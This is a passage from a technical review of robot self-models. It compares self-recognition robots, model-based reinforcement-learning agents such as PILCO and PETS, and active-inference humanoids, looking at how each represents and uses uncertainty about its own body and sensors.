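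These traces show that such a probability can reflect errors in the training labels rather than the robot's uncertainty about where its body is. If the other body always stood in the same place and 10% of the outlines were wrong, training with squared error would push the predicted pixels there towards 0.1, the share of wrong labels. The robot uses the similarity scores from the self-recognition step only to choose which outline to learn from. These scores could also serve as a measure of confidence, for example by giving doubtful outlines less weight in training.

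### Is this self-awareness?

Lipson told Columbia Engineering in 2022 that "self-modeling is a primitive form of self-awareness". He argued that an accurate self-model helps a robot, an animal or a human function and make better decisions. He also called the robot's version of self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans". The team used the term "Kinematic Self-Awareness" for the single-camera robot, according to Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*.

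If self-awareness means having a usable model of one's own body, the claim is true by definition. Lipson's argument supports the view that such a model is useful, which few roboticists would deny. His argument gives no reason to think that the robot experiences anything, and Metzinger regarded the Cornell robot's self-model as unconscious.

A third meaning lies between these two. Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, set experience aside and ask what a minimal robotic self would have to do. They propose that its mechanisms should answer two questions: "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" The Columbia arms have no mechanism for answering the first, because the researchers had already isolated the arm in the data. The network is a self-model only because it is used to control the arm whose shape it learned. Given the joint readings and images of a neighbouring arm,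 it would have learned that arm's shape just as well.

The humanoid can answer the first question, at least when it has to choose between two outlines, but not the second. If a person bent the robot's elbow, the joint sensors would report the new angle and the outline would still match, although the robot had not caused the movement. The walking robot comes closer, because it predicts what its own commands will do and compares the prediction with what happens. But a shove could cause a mismatch as easily as a broken leg could, and the robot cannot tell them apart. "Primitive self-awareness" is therefore a generous description, because these robots have different parts of what a minimal self would need and none has all of them.

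### The four questions

| | Full-body model (2022) | Single-camera model (2025) | Walking robot (2025) | Humanoid (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body or behaviour? | Yes, its whole surface | Yes, the space it fills | Yes, how commands move it | Yes, the space it fills |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | No | No, density is not a probability | No | Only in name, as an occupancy probability |
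| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it predict its own precision? | No, though it compares new errors with old ones | No | No | No |

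## Reinforcement-learning agents with uncertain models of their own dynamics

Some reinforcement-learning agents use their uncertainty about their own dynamics when they plan. The Cornell robot stopped using its uncertainty estimate when it planned its walk, and the robots that learned their shape from images had no such estimate. The reinforcement-learning agents learn a dynamics model by moving, and judge each plan by what would happen under the range of dynamics consistent with their data. Two algorithms, PILCO from 2011 and PETS from 2018, showed how to do this, and many agents from 2025 and 2026 still build on the same ideas.

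### A dynamics model that is mostly a body model

The half-cheetah, a standard test for such agents, is a simulated two-dimensional runner with two legs and six motorised joints. Its state consists of 17 numbers, of which 12 are the angles and speeds of its joints and five describe the height, tilt and motion of its trunk. The state of ANYmal D, a real four-legged robot, also mostly describes its joints. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) represents it with 45 numbers: 12 joint angles, 12 joint speeds, 12 joint torques, and nine numbers for the trunk's velocity, rotation and tilt.

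Neither list includes the ground, but the model still includes its effects, as happened with the robot walking on sand. The model mostly describes the body because the state does, but it doesn't distinguish the body from its surroundings.

### How planning exploits a model's errors

Like the walking robot with the camera, an agent that picks the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick one whose result its model overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 plans that would each earn 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 15 on average, but the plan the agent picks will still earn 10.

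Overrating a plan causes a greater loss when the plan is bad. A model trained only on upright walking might predict that a runner keeps gaining speed as it leans further forward, because the data include no falls. A planner that maximizes speed will choose that movement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this kind of search can turn a small error in a model into a dangerous one. A physical robot would have to fall to get the experience that would correct the model.

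### PILCO and the pendulum

In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) attributed the problem to models that represent only one possible version of the dynamics. Far from the training data, such a model's predictions are essentially arbitrary, but the planner treats them as certain. PILCO predicts the change in state with a Gaussian process. To predict several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction and its variance back in as the next input. The resulting distribution is too complicated to calculate exactly, so PILCO approximates it at every step by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

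The algorithm then adjusts a controller to reduce its expected cost. For a state at distance d from the target, the cost is:

cost = 1 − exp(−d²/w²)

Here w sets how near the target the body must be for the cost to be low. PILCO averages this cost over the predicted distribution, so uncertainty can lower or raise a plan's expected cost. In one dimension with w = 1, if the model predicts a distance of 3 with certainty, the cost is almost 1. If the prediction instead has a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost falls to 0.88, because the body might end up nearer than predicted. When the mean prediction is exactly on target, the same standard deviation raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.67. Minimizing the expected cost therefore favors uncertain outcomes far from the target and predictable ones near it.

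Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum. PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience, while the earlier methods they compared it with needed at least ten times as much. In simulation, it learned to balance a robotic unicycle from about 30 seconds of experience and succeeded in roughly 93% of 1,000 test runs.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen also tested the method on a simulated pendulum, keeping the model's average predictions but removing their variance, and learning failed. The first random movements had not brought the pendulum near the upright position, so the model had no data from that region, yet its predictions there were treated as certain. Nothing else in the method changed, so this is direct evidence that the uncertainty mattered, although they report the comparison only briefly.

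PILCO treats the model's error at each step much like independent noise, so it can underestimate how much the total error varies. If each of 100 steps adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the total error has a standard deviation of 10 mm. If a wrong link length causes the same error at every step, the total error has a standard deviation of 100 mm.

### PETS: plans that have to work in several models

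Gaussian processes need much more computation as data accumulate, and they often assume smooth motion, so they model a pendulum better than a foot hitting the floor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) replaced them with an ensemble of five neural networks. They called the method probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling (PETS).

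Each network takes the current state and a motor command. For every number in the state, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next value. Training compares these with the observed value s and minimises a loss that comes from the likelihood of a normal distribution:

loss = (s − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The second penalises large variances, so the network can't minimise the loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere. For an error of 2, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 4, a variance of 4 gives about 2.4 and a variance of 16 gives about 3.0. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict how large its errors usually are in a given situation.

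A learned dynamics model's predicted variance is reliable only near the training data. Farther away, Chua and colleagues found that the variance sometimes collapsed to zero or grew without limit. They fixed this by keeping the variance within the range it had taken on the training data.

To represent epistemic uncertainty, the software trains each of the five networks on its own sample of the recorded movements. It draws the samples with replacement, so each one omits about 37% of the movements and repeats some of the others.

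At every time step, the agent plans as follows:

1. The software draws many candidate sequences of motor commands.
2. For each sequence, it places 20 imagined copies of the body, or particles, in the current state and assigns each one to a network.
3. The network predicts a mean and variance for the particle's next state, and the software draws that state at random from the predicted distribution. It repeats this until the end of the sequence.
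4. The sequence's score is its total reward, averaged over the particles.
5. The software draws new sequences similar to the best ones and scores them in the same way.
6. The agent carries out only the first command of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches.

After each trial, the networks train again on all the data so far.

Averaging over the particles makes errors harder to exploit, because a plan that relies on one network's mistake will usually score badly under the others. The Cornell robot judged gaits only on its best candidate body, so it lacked this protection.

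PETS gives no separate penalty or bonus for uncertainty, but uncertainty still limits how far ahead the agent effectively plans. As the particles spread out, the distant rewards of different plans become more alike, so they have less influence on which plan the agent chooses. Chua and colleagues found that PETS therefore coped well with planning horizons too long for a model without uncertainty.

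### Splitting the predicted variance

A particle can change networks at every step or keep the same one throughout. Keeping the same one reflects the idea that the body has fixed but unknown dynamics, which PILCO's treatment of errors as fresh noise does not. It also lets the software separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For a single prediction by B networks, the split is:

total variance = (1/B) Σ σᵦ² + (1/B) Σ (μᵦ − μ̄)²

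The first term, the average predicted variance, is the aleatoric part. The second, the networks' disagreement around their overall mean μ̄, is the epistemic part. Suppose three networks predict the angle of a knee after the next command:

| | Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Squared distance from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 40° | 4 | 16 |
| Network 2 | 43° | 1 | 1 |
| Network 3 | 49° | 4 | 25 |
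| Average | 44° | 3 | 14 |

The total variance is 3 + 14 = 17, and most of it comes from lack of data. If more practice brought the means to 43°, 44° and 45° without changing the predicted variances, the total would fall to about 3.7, with only 0.7 coming from the remaining disagreement.

Like the Cornell robot, an agent learning its own dynamics should seek out actions with high epistemic variance, where its predictions are uncertain because it has too little data. PETS can separate this variance from the randomness of the dynamics, but does not use it to explore. A later agent, Plan2Explore, does so by treating disagreement among its models' predictions as a reward, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

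### What uncertainty contributed to PETS

On the half-cheetah, PETS needed about 1/8 as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two widely used algorithms that learn a policy without a dynamics model. PETS reached Proximal Policy Optimization's final performance in fewer than 100 trials on all four test tasks, which were simulated. The learning curves show the best reward so far in each run, averaged over ten runs, so they don't show whether an agent sometimes got worse.

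Chua and colleagues then tested the model with parts removed. The full version, an ensemble of networks that each predict a variance, did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. A single network with a predicted variance came next, followed closely by an ensemble without predicted variances. A single network that predicted only the next state did worst. Changing how the particles moved through the networks made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the model itself.

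Predicting a variance helped slightly more than having an ensemble, which is surprising because the simulator adds no noise to the half-cheetah's movements. The predicted variance probably covers what a network cannot fit, such as the sudden change in speed when a foot lands. If so, the "aleatoric" term partly measures the model's limitations rather than randomness in the body. The ablation still supports the claim that modeling uncertainty improves planning, but it does not cleanly separate the contributions of the two kinds of uncertainty.

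### Robots that train in their own predictions

More recent agents often use the dynamics model to train a policy on imagined movements instead of planning afresh at each step. The policy can exploit errors in the model just as a planner can. The robots of Li, Krause and Hutter show this clearly. Their model has five prediction heads on a shared network, and they subtract a penalty from the imagined reward:

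adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards inside the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 worked well. Li and colleagues also trained a policy from about an hour of data recorded on a physical ANYmal D, without a physics simulator, and their video shows the robot walking with that policy.

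Another approach is to end an imagined run when the model becomes unreliable. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, do this when disagreement passes a threshold or when small errors have added up over many steps. They also try to keep disagreement from appearing as noise in the imagined movements. In the knee example, particles assigned to random networks would scatter with a variance of 17, although the predicted noise averages only 3. A policy trained on such movements would be fitted to a far more erratic body than the real one. With these methods, a small unicycle robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real data and substantially outperformed a conventional planning controller. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) also uses disagreement to decide when to end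 imagined runs, with thresholds for ANYmal D and a simulated ant-like robot.

These successes do not depend on disagreement matching the size of the errors. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published ANYmal model and found that disagreement ranked its errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from an accurate estimate. One reason is that the software averages the five heads' predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all of them, so their separate errors cannot build up. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33%.

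A larger λ cannot fully compensate for the measure being too small, because the shortfall grows as the model predicts further ahead instead of staying at a constant factor. Singh trained no policy and tested only one robot with one gait, so it is unknown how much this matters for walking.

Disagreement can also be low when the model is badly wrong. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, compresses camera images into a small internal state and predicts how that state will change. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that imagined runs of such models tend to drift back towards familiar states. The ensemble's members agree about those states, so disagreement falls even as the predicted body moves further from its position in the simulator. The model also overestimated the rewards. For another family of image-based models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*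 (2026) found that disagreement ranked errors fairly well for movements typical of the task, but found no clear relationship between disagreement and error for random movements.

An agent can estimate its model's error well and still misjudge danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a wheeled robot crossing an arena with fixed and moving obstacles that its sensors could only partly detect. Penalising disagreement raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 26% to 34%, while penalising closeness to obstacles lowered it to 1%. The disagreement penalty favoured predictable routes, which can still pass right beside an obstacle. Wang limits the conclusion to partly observed settings like this one, but it shows why a robot that knows its body well may still need a separate measure of risk.

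### A walker that relearns after a fault

An agent can also wait until its predictions fail before learning again. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, do this with DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. As the robot moves, the model repeatedly predicts the next 15 steps. The software compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow and averages the absolute errors over all steps and sensor variables. It does the same for the reward. If either average rises more than three standard deviations above its recent mean, the agent starts training its model and policy again, using only data from after the change.

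The first test used a simulated two-legged figure that had learned to walk. Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint to imitate a damaged motor, and the figure began to fall. The software detected the change quickly, and the figure was walking again in fewer than 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time. It still tripped occasionally and earned slightly less reward than before. These results are averages over ten runs.

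They then simulated ANYmal, an industrial robot, and cut the top speed of the three motors in its right hind leg to a third. In nine runs, its gait became stable again after about four minutes on average. In another run it never did, and the software eventually ended the attempt. The software can detect such failures because it also checks whether several measures of learning have settled.

The only physical robot was a one-tenth-scale model car that had learned to drive in simulation. Prediction errors rose sharply as soon as the policy moved to the physical car. After about eight minutes of relearning, the car drove steadily, and it took roughly another half hour to reach the reward it had earned in simulation. Putting socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip then lowered the reward by about 20%. The average prediction error hardly changed, although the error for the car's rate of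 turning clearly rose.

Averaging can hide a fault like this. Suppose a robot has 20 sensor variables, each with a typical error of 0.10, and the average error has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the error in one variable jumps to 0.50, the average rises only to 0.12, well below the trigger at 0.16. Slow wear could also escape detection if the recent mean rises along with the errors.

This method uses prediction error rather than uncertainty about the model. DreamerV3 predicts probability distributions for its internal state, but the trigger does not use them. The three-standard-deviation rule is based on how much past errors varied, not on a learned prediction of the agent's error in each situation. Measured error has an advantage over disagreement because the model's predictions are checked against the sensors, even if its imagined states drift towards familiar ones. However, the robot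 must move before the error can be measured, so the trigger cannot warn that a planned movement is risky. The tests show that the method can work, but its reliability is unclear because Domberg and Schildbach report no false-alarm rate and do not compare it with other methods.

### The four questions

| | PILCO (2011) | PETS (2018) | ANYmal model of Li and colleagues (2025) | Domberg and Schildbach's agents (2026) |
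|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body or behaviour? | Yes, but not separately from the world | Yes, but not separately from the world | Yes, but not separately from the world | Yes, but not separately from the world |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | Yes, as a Gaussian process's variance | Yes, as disagreement among five networks | Yes, as disagreement among five heads, though it is too small | No |
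| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | Yes, it changes the expected cost of a controller | Yes, it changes the score of a plan | Yes, it lowers the reward in training | No, only measured error does |
| Does it predict its own precision? | No, though it predicts how widely its forecasts will scatter | Partly, during learning | No | No |

On the half-cheetah, PETS has embodied self-precision, though its model also includes the effects of the ground. Unlike the Cornell robot, PETS keeps this self-precision while it acts. It also comes closer to expected precision than any robot discussed so far, because each network predicts a variance from the state and command alone, before the outcome is known, and the loss divides the squared error by that variance. If the trunk's speed is hard to predict whenever a foot lands, an error at that moment changes the network's prediction less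 than an equal error in mid-stride.

This weighting affects only what PETS learns. When acting, PETS treats every sensor reading as the body's true state, regardless of the variance it predicted a moment earlier. It therefore still lacks expected precision in Limanowski and Friston's sense.

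## Humanoid robots that weigh their senses by precision

Robots built on active inference, unlike PETS, weight each sensor reading by an explicit precision while they move. Their uncertainty is mostly about posture, such as the current angle of an elbow, and about how reliably each sense measures it. A person may set the precision by hand, the robot may estimate it from recent errors, or a higher level of the robot's model may predict it. Only the third would give the robot expected precision in Limanowski and Friston's sense.

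### Free energy for one joint

Suppose an elbow has two sensors. An encoder in the joint reads the angle y₁, and software works out a second reading, y₂, from a camera image. The robot believes that the angle is μ. If the sensors have precisions p₁ and p₂, the free energy is, apart from a constant:

F = ½ [p₁(y₁ − μ)² + p₂(y₂ − μ)² − ln p₁ − ln p₂]

The squared terms measure how badly the belief fits the readings. Each sensor's contribution to F is the PETS loss written with precision in place of variance. As in PETS, the logarithm stops the robot from lowering F by setting a sensor's precision close to zero.

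The robot lowers F by changing three things in small steps, each in the direction in which F falls. The step size k can differ between them:

change in belief = k [p₁(y₁ − μ) + p₂(y₂ − μ)]

change in motor command = −k [p₁(y₁ − μ) + p₂(y₂ − μ)]

change in ln p₁ = k [1 − p₁(y₁ − μ)²]

The belief settles at the precision-weighted average of the two readings, as in the forearm example. F does not contain the motor command, so the rule for the command also assumes that a larger command raises both readings equally. The first two rules then contain the same sum with opposite signs, so the belief moves towards the readings while the arm moves the readings towards the belief.

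These two rules alone would soon bring the arm to rest wherever it happened to be. To move the arm to a goal angle g, the standard controller adds g to the free energy as if it were further evidence about the arm's angle. For an arm at rest, the extra term is ½q(g − μ)², where q is the precision of the goal. Suppose both sensors read 20 degrees with a combined precision of 5, and the goal is 50 degrees with a precision of 5. The belief settles at 35 degrees. The readings are now 15 degrees below the belief, so the command rises and the arm moves until the readings, belief and goal are all 50 degrees.

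The third rule does not change the precision when the precision equals the inverse of the squared error. With small steps, the precision tracks the inverse of the average squared error over recent readings. This rule updates the precision while the robot is moving, whereas PETS learns its variances between trials.

### How a frozen encoder loses its weight

Suppose the elbow moves from 20 to 30 degrees but the encoder has frozen at 20. The camera and a prediction from the joint's measured speed both give 30 degrees. To keep the arithmetic short, assume their combined precision stays at 1. The encoder's precision also starts at 1, and in each round the software sets it directly to the inverse of the squared error.

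| Round | Encoder's precision | Belief | Encoder's error | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25.0° | −5.0° | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 29.6° | −9.6° | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 29.9° | −9.9° | 0.010 |

As the encoder loses weight, the belief moves away from the encoder's reading, which increases the encoder's error and lowers its precision further. No one has to choose a threshold at which the encoder counts as broken. A real controller adjusts precision in much smaller steps, because otherwise a single error that happened to be as small as 0.1 degrees would raise a sensor's precision to 100.

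The method can also discount the wrong sensor. Suppose the robot has no prediction from the joint's speed and learns both sensors' precisions, starting at 1 for the encoder and 0.25 for the camera. Its belief starts at 22 degrees, which differs from the frozen encoder's reading by 2 degrees and from the healthy camera's by 8. The camera loses weight faster, and the robot ends up relying on the encoder. When two sensors disagree, the errors alone favour the one that started with the higher precision, so the robot needs a third source of evidence.

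### Reaching with the iCub

*Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots* (Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng, 2019) applies the first two rules to the iCub, a child-sized humanoid. The robot's body model is an engineered kinematic model of three arm joints and one torso joint. Encoders measure the joint angles, and the robot's eye cameras locate a coloured marker on its hand. For each candidate posture, the body model predicts where the marker should appear.

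In the first test, the robot reached ten times for each of four places in its left eye's view. With the encoders alone, it did not reach all of them, because the body model did not quite match the real arm. With vision alone, it reached every target but took a roundabout path. With both senses, it took the shortest path. The researchers then added random noise to the encoder readings. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees made little difference, but 40 degrees made the arm oscillate and arrive late.

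The researchers set the variances behind these results by hand and normally kept them constant. When they set the encoder variance too low, the robot could not do the task with very noisy readings. It could not detect that the encoders had become unreliable, so its robustness depended on a person choosing suitable variances. Oliver and colleagues point out that the robot could in theory optimise the variances too.

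Oliver and colleagues also had a person hold a similar marker on a tool and shift it sideways. The robot moved its arm the opposite way to bring the marker back to the target, and it revised its belief about its posture. With the marker on the forearm, the mismatch was too large for the robot to bring the marker all the way to the target. The researchers compare this to a simple body illusion and predict that people in the rubber-hand illusion should make small involuntary movements. Lanillos and van Gerven (2021) report in *Neuroscience-Inspired Perception-Action in Robotics* that later experiments found evidence of such movements.

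Finally, the robot reached for the eight corners of an imaginary box. The mean distance between hand and target was 0.67 cm, against 1.69 cm for the iCub's standard software, which computes joint angles by solving the body model's kinematic equations backwards. This comparison provides little evidence about precision, because only the active inference controller corrected its movements by sight, which it did once the hand came into view. The cameras also supplied the hand positions used to score both methods. A fairer comparison would have used a conventional controller that also had visual feedback.

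### Telling self from other in a mirror

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, used precision to help a robot decide whether the arm it saw was its own. TIAGo, a wheeled humanoid with a seven-joint arm, stood in front of a mirror and waved its hand left and right, pausing at random so that it could not recognize the hand by its rhythm. At first it could not predict where the reflected hand would appear. It collected up to 200 observations over at most 20 seconds and trained a small neural network to predict the hand's position in the image from the joint angles.

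The robot then went on waving and added up evidence. For a visual error e and a visual precision p, one reading contributes, apart from a constant:

evidence = −½ (p e² − ln p) + ln c

The first part is the negative of the camera's contribution to the free energy. The second uses c, the probability that the movement in the image resulted from the robot's own movement. A pre-trained classifier estimates this probability.

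TIAGo recognised itself in all 100 runs, ten in each of ten positions. It then faced a similar robot that made the same movements with different pauses. The network could not learn to predict the other robot's hand from TIAGo's joint angles, so the prediction errors stayed large and TIAGo classified the other robot as not itself. It did the same with a person who tried to copy its movements. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly synchronised partner would fool it.

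They found the choice of variance crucial. If the precision p, the inverse of the variance, is 1, an error of 2 units contributes −2 to the evidence and an error of 6 contributes −18, so the robot tells them apart easily but may fail to recognize itself when its own sensors are noisy. If p is 1/16, the contributions are about −1.5 and −2.5, and an imitator becomes much harder to exclude. As on the iCub, the precisions that weight the errors were set in advance. The network also learns from data to output a variance with each predicted hand position. That variance is used to calculate how the prediction changes with posture, but it doesn't replace the preset weights.

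Lanillos and colleagues replace the question "is that me?" with whether the robot generated the sensations. Their classifier goes further than the 2026 humanoid that matched outlines to joint readings, because it looks for the visual effect of a movement under way. It still can't determine who caused the movement, as the synchronised partner shows. In their overview a year later, Lanillos and van Gerven say that robots have a basic answer to "is this me?" but call "did I do it?" an evasive question. TIAGo also could not pass the mirror test used with animals, in which an animal must connect a mark in the reflection with a place on its own body.

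### A belief pulled towards the goal

Precision has a more practical use in industrial arms, where an encoder can fail in the middle of a task. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), a survey, describes an early scheme in which a simulated two-joint arm recovered from a frozen encoder or a misaligned camera. The controller tracked the sensory errors in its free energy and stopped relying on a sensor whose errors grew too large. It needed no separate monitoring signal or backup controller.

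The scheme's belief about the arm's position was biased toward the goal, a flaw its developers later traced to the standard controller. In the example with the goal at 50 degrees, the arm was at 20 and both sensors read 20, but the belief was 35. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) derives this bias in general. The belief is a weighted mix of measurement and goal, so it is accurate only once the arm has reached the goal.

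The bias causes two problems:

- **False alarms.** The sensory errors jump whenever someone changes the goal, even if every sensor works.
- **Wrong precisions.** A perfect encoder in the example has an error of 15 degrees, so the precision rule would push its variance towards 225. The learned number then reflects how far the arm is from its goal as well as how noisy the sensor is.

The standard controller can also strain the motors in a collision, but for a different reason. Its free energy does not contain the motor command, so it computes the command by adding up the sensory errors over time. If an obstacle blocks the arm, the error persists and the command keeps growing until the motors reach their limit.

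*Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) removes the bias by no longer treating the goal as evidence about the body. Its free energy includes the motor command u as a separate quantity, and the goal appears only in a term of the form (u − u\*)², where u\* is the command that an ordinary controller would issue for the current belief and goal. The robot minimises this term by setting u equal to u\*. The term is then zero and does not affect the belief, which depends only on the readings and on a prediction from the previous moment.

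### Switching a sensor off or turning it down

With the bias gone, a large sensory error is better evidence of a fault. Baioumy and colleagues measured how the errors vary when all the sensors work, then set the alarm threshold to keep the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. To identify the failed sensor, the software runs two further estimates, one from the joint sensors alone and one from the camera alone. This avoids the problem in the two-sensor example, where the more trusted sensor is assumed to be correct.

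Once the software has identified the faulty sensor, it sets that sensor's precision to zero. In a simulated test, the first joint's encoder froze eight seconds into a series of movements, and the software reacted within 60 milliseconds. The joint came to rest 0.15 degrees from its target, compared with 9.6 degrees when the precisions stayed fixed. When the camera shifted by 4 cm instead, the error was about 0.01 degrees with recovery and 1 degree without. The precisions were set by hand, and the software can change them only by setting one to zero.

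Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, replaced the switch with the third rule, so that the robot estimates each sensor's precision from its own errors as it moves. They tested it on the same kind of simulated arm with the same frozen encoder. Converted from mean squared errors, these are the typical errors in the robot's belief about the faulty joint:

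| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Fixed precisions | 3.4° |
| Precision learned all the time | 0.42° |
| Precision learned only after an alarm | 0.45° |
| Precision set to zero after an alarm | 0.14° |

Learning removes most of the error, but switching the sensor off works about three times better. A frozen encoder suits a switch best because its readings are worthless. Gradual learning should be more useful when a sensor becomes noisier but still carries some information, though the experiment did not include such a fault. Learning needs no threshold and no data from healthy operation, but it also raises no alarm, so a technician might not find out that the arm had lost an encoder.

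Baioumy and colleagues acknowledge that learning from one reading at a time can make the belief noisier. They suggest giving the robot a gamma posterior over the precision, with parameters a and b and mean a/b. After an error e, a rises by ½ and b by e²/2. If both start at 5, the mean precision is 1, and an error of 3 lowers it to 5.5/9.5, or about 0.58. Setting the precision to the inverse of the squared error would have lowered it to 0.11. The posterior lowers it less because it also takes the sensor's earlier behavior into account. A later paper, *Beta Residuals* (2022), also applies Bayesian inference and precision learning to sensor faults.

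They call the mean a/b the "expected precision", but the idea is narrower than Limanowski and Friston's. It summarises past errors, on the assumption that the next reading will be as reliable as the earlier ones. A robot about to enter a dim room would give its camera full weight until the first bad images arrived.

### Precision from a higher level

Three works from 2026 deal with learned reliability in other ways, but none uses a physical robot. *Sensory Precision Inference for Multimodal Arbitration under Uncertainty* (Mišić and Horii, 2026) comes closest to a system that predicts its own precision. Its model identifies handwritten digits from an image and from artificial "sound" and "touch" signals. Several digits share the same touch signal, so touch is more informative for some digits than for others. A neural network uses the model's current belief to predict how precise each sense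 should be. The model then adjusts both the belief and the precisions to lower the free energy.

Mišić and Horii compared this with a version whose precisions were fixed and equal, and with one that learned precisions only from current errors. When they added noise to one sense, both adaptive versions gave it less weight, but only the full version also gave more weight to the others. When the inputs to two senses came from different digits and the researchers tilted the initial precisions towards one sense, the fixed version settled on the favoured digit at a rate near chance. Both adaptive versions did so more often, and the full version did so most often. In the full version, a higher level does predict precision, although its first prediction already draws on the current readings. The model has no body, and its inputs do not change over time.

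The simulated forager in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) has a body of a kind, with three needs whose levels it infers from noisy internal signals as it moves around a grid. Its designers give it the map and the rules by which its needs change, but it learns the precision, or reliability, of each signal from data. These signals concern the internal states that matter to Seth and Tsakiris, which the work on robot arms and humanoids leaves out.

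A robot can also behave as if it weighted its senses by precision without representing precision anywhere. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) studied simulated robots that learned to handle objects by copying demonstrations with noisy object positions. Because the demonstrators steered towards the object, the robot's own posture carries information about where the object is. The trained policies combined the two sources, giving the noisy reading a weight of V/(V + s²), where V is the error variance of the estimate from posture and s² is the noise in the reading. This formula, which is again the precision-weighted average, predicted how strongly policies responded to the reading in ten new cases, with a mean error of 0.025. But the weight comes from training, and such a policy has no separate precision for a controller to turn down when a sensor fails.

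### Are these only filters?

Engineers have long combined noisy sensors with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state and then corrects it by a fraction of the prediction error. The fraction depends on the precisions, as the weight w does in the forearm example. A sceptic can therefore say that active inference adds new names to an old method, and the mathematics supports this. Baltieri and Isomura (2021), in *Kalman filters as the steady-state solution of gradient descent*, derive the Kalman filter by minimising free energy, and Baioumy and colleagues say that in their unbiased controller the readings and predictions shape the belief "exactly as in a Kalman filter".

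The control method is familiar too. Baioumy and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that, under certain assumptions, the standard active inference controller is a PI controller, which responds to the current error and to its accumulated sum. Lanillos and van Gerven report that active inference controllers kept a seven-joint arm accurate under gravity as strong as Jupiter's, while the arm's built-in controller did worse. This is one of the method's more striking results, but it looks less special given that a controller that accumulates error will generally push harder against any steady extra load.

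Defenders of active inference can point to a real difference from conventional control. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) compares the theory with LQG control, a standard method that joins a Kalman filter to an optimal controller. In LQG control, the filter receives the commands that the controller sends. In the standard version of active inference, it does not, and a single quantity drives both perception and action. For robots, this difference has brought problems as well as benefits. Mixing the goal into the belief caused the false alarms and the wrong precisions, and the fix made the design more conventional.

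A better reply is that the objection concerns originality, not the robot's abilities. An arm that weights evidence about its own posture by precision does so whether its designer calls the algorithm active inference or filtering. This reply implies that an ordinary factory arm with a Kalman filter on its joint angles has as much embodied self-precision as the iCub. Anyone who finds that absurd will want more than precision weighting before speaking of a self. Limanowski and Friston's account also requires a higher level that predicts precision, which neither the iCub nor the factory arm has.

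### The four questions

| | iCub (2019) | TIAGo (2020) | Arm that switches sensors off (2021) | Arm that learns precision (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body or behaviour? | Yes, its posture | Yes, its posture and where its hand appears | Yes, its posture | Yes, its posture |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | Partly, as a fixed precision for each sense | Partly, as fixed precisions and a learned variance | Partly, as fixed precisions | Partly, as precisions that change with its errors |
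| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | Yes, it weights each error | Yes, and it affects self-recognition | Yes, and a fault removes a sensor | Yes, and a bad sensor gradually loses influence |
| Where does the precision come from? | Set by hand | Set by hand, apart from the learned variance | Set by hand, then zero after a fault | Estimated from data |
| Does it predict its own precision? | No | No, though its network predicts a variance for each posture | No | No |

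The second answer is "partly" because these precisions describe how well each sense measures the robot's posture, and none of the robots' models allows for an error in the stored body shape. If the learning arm's forearm bent, its encoder and camera readings would start to conflict, even though both sensors worked perfectly. The arm would respond by giving one sensor less weight. To identify the real cause, its model would have to include a bent forearm as a possible explanation.

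## Correcting a robot's commands with a posterior over possible bodies

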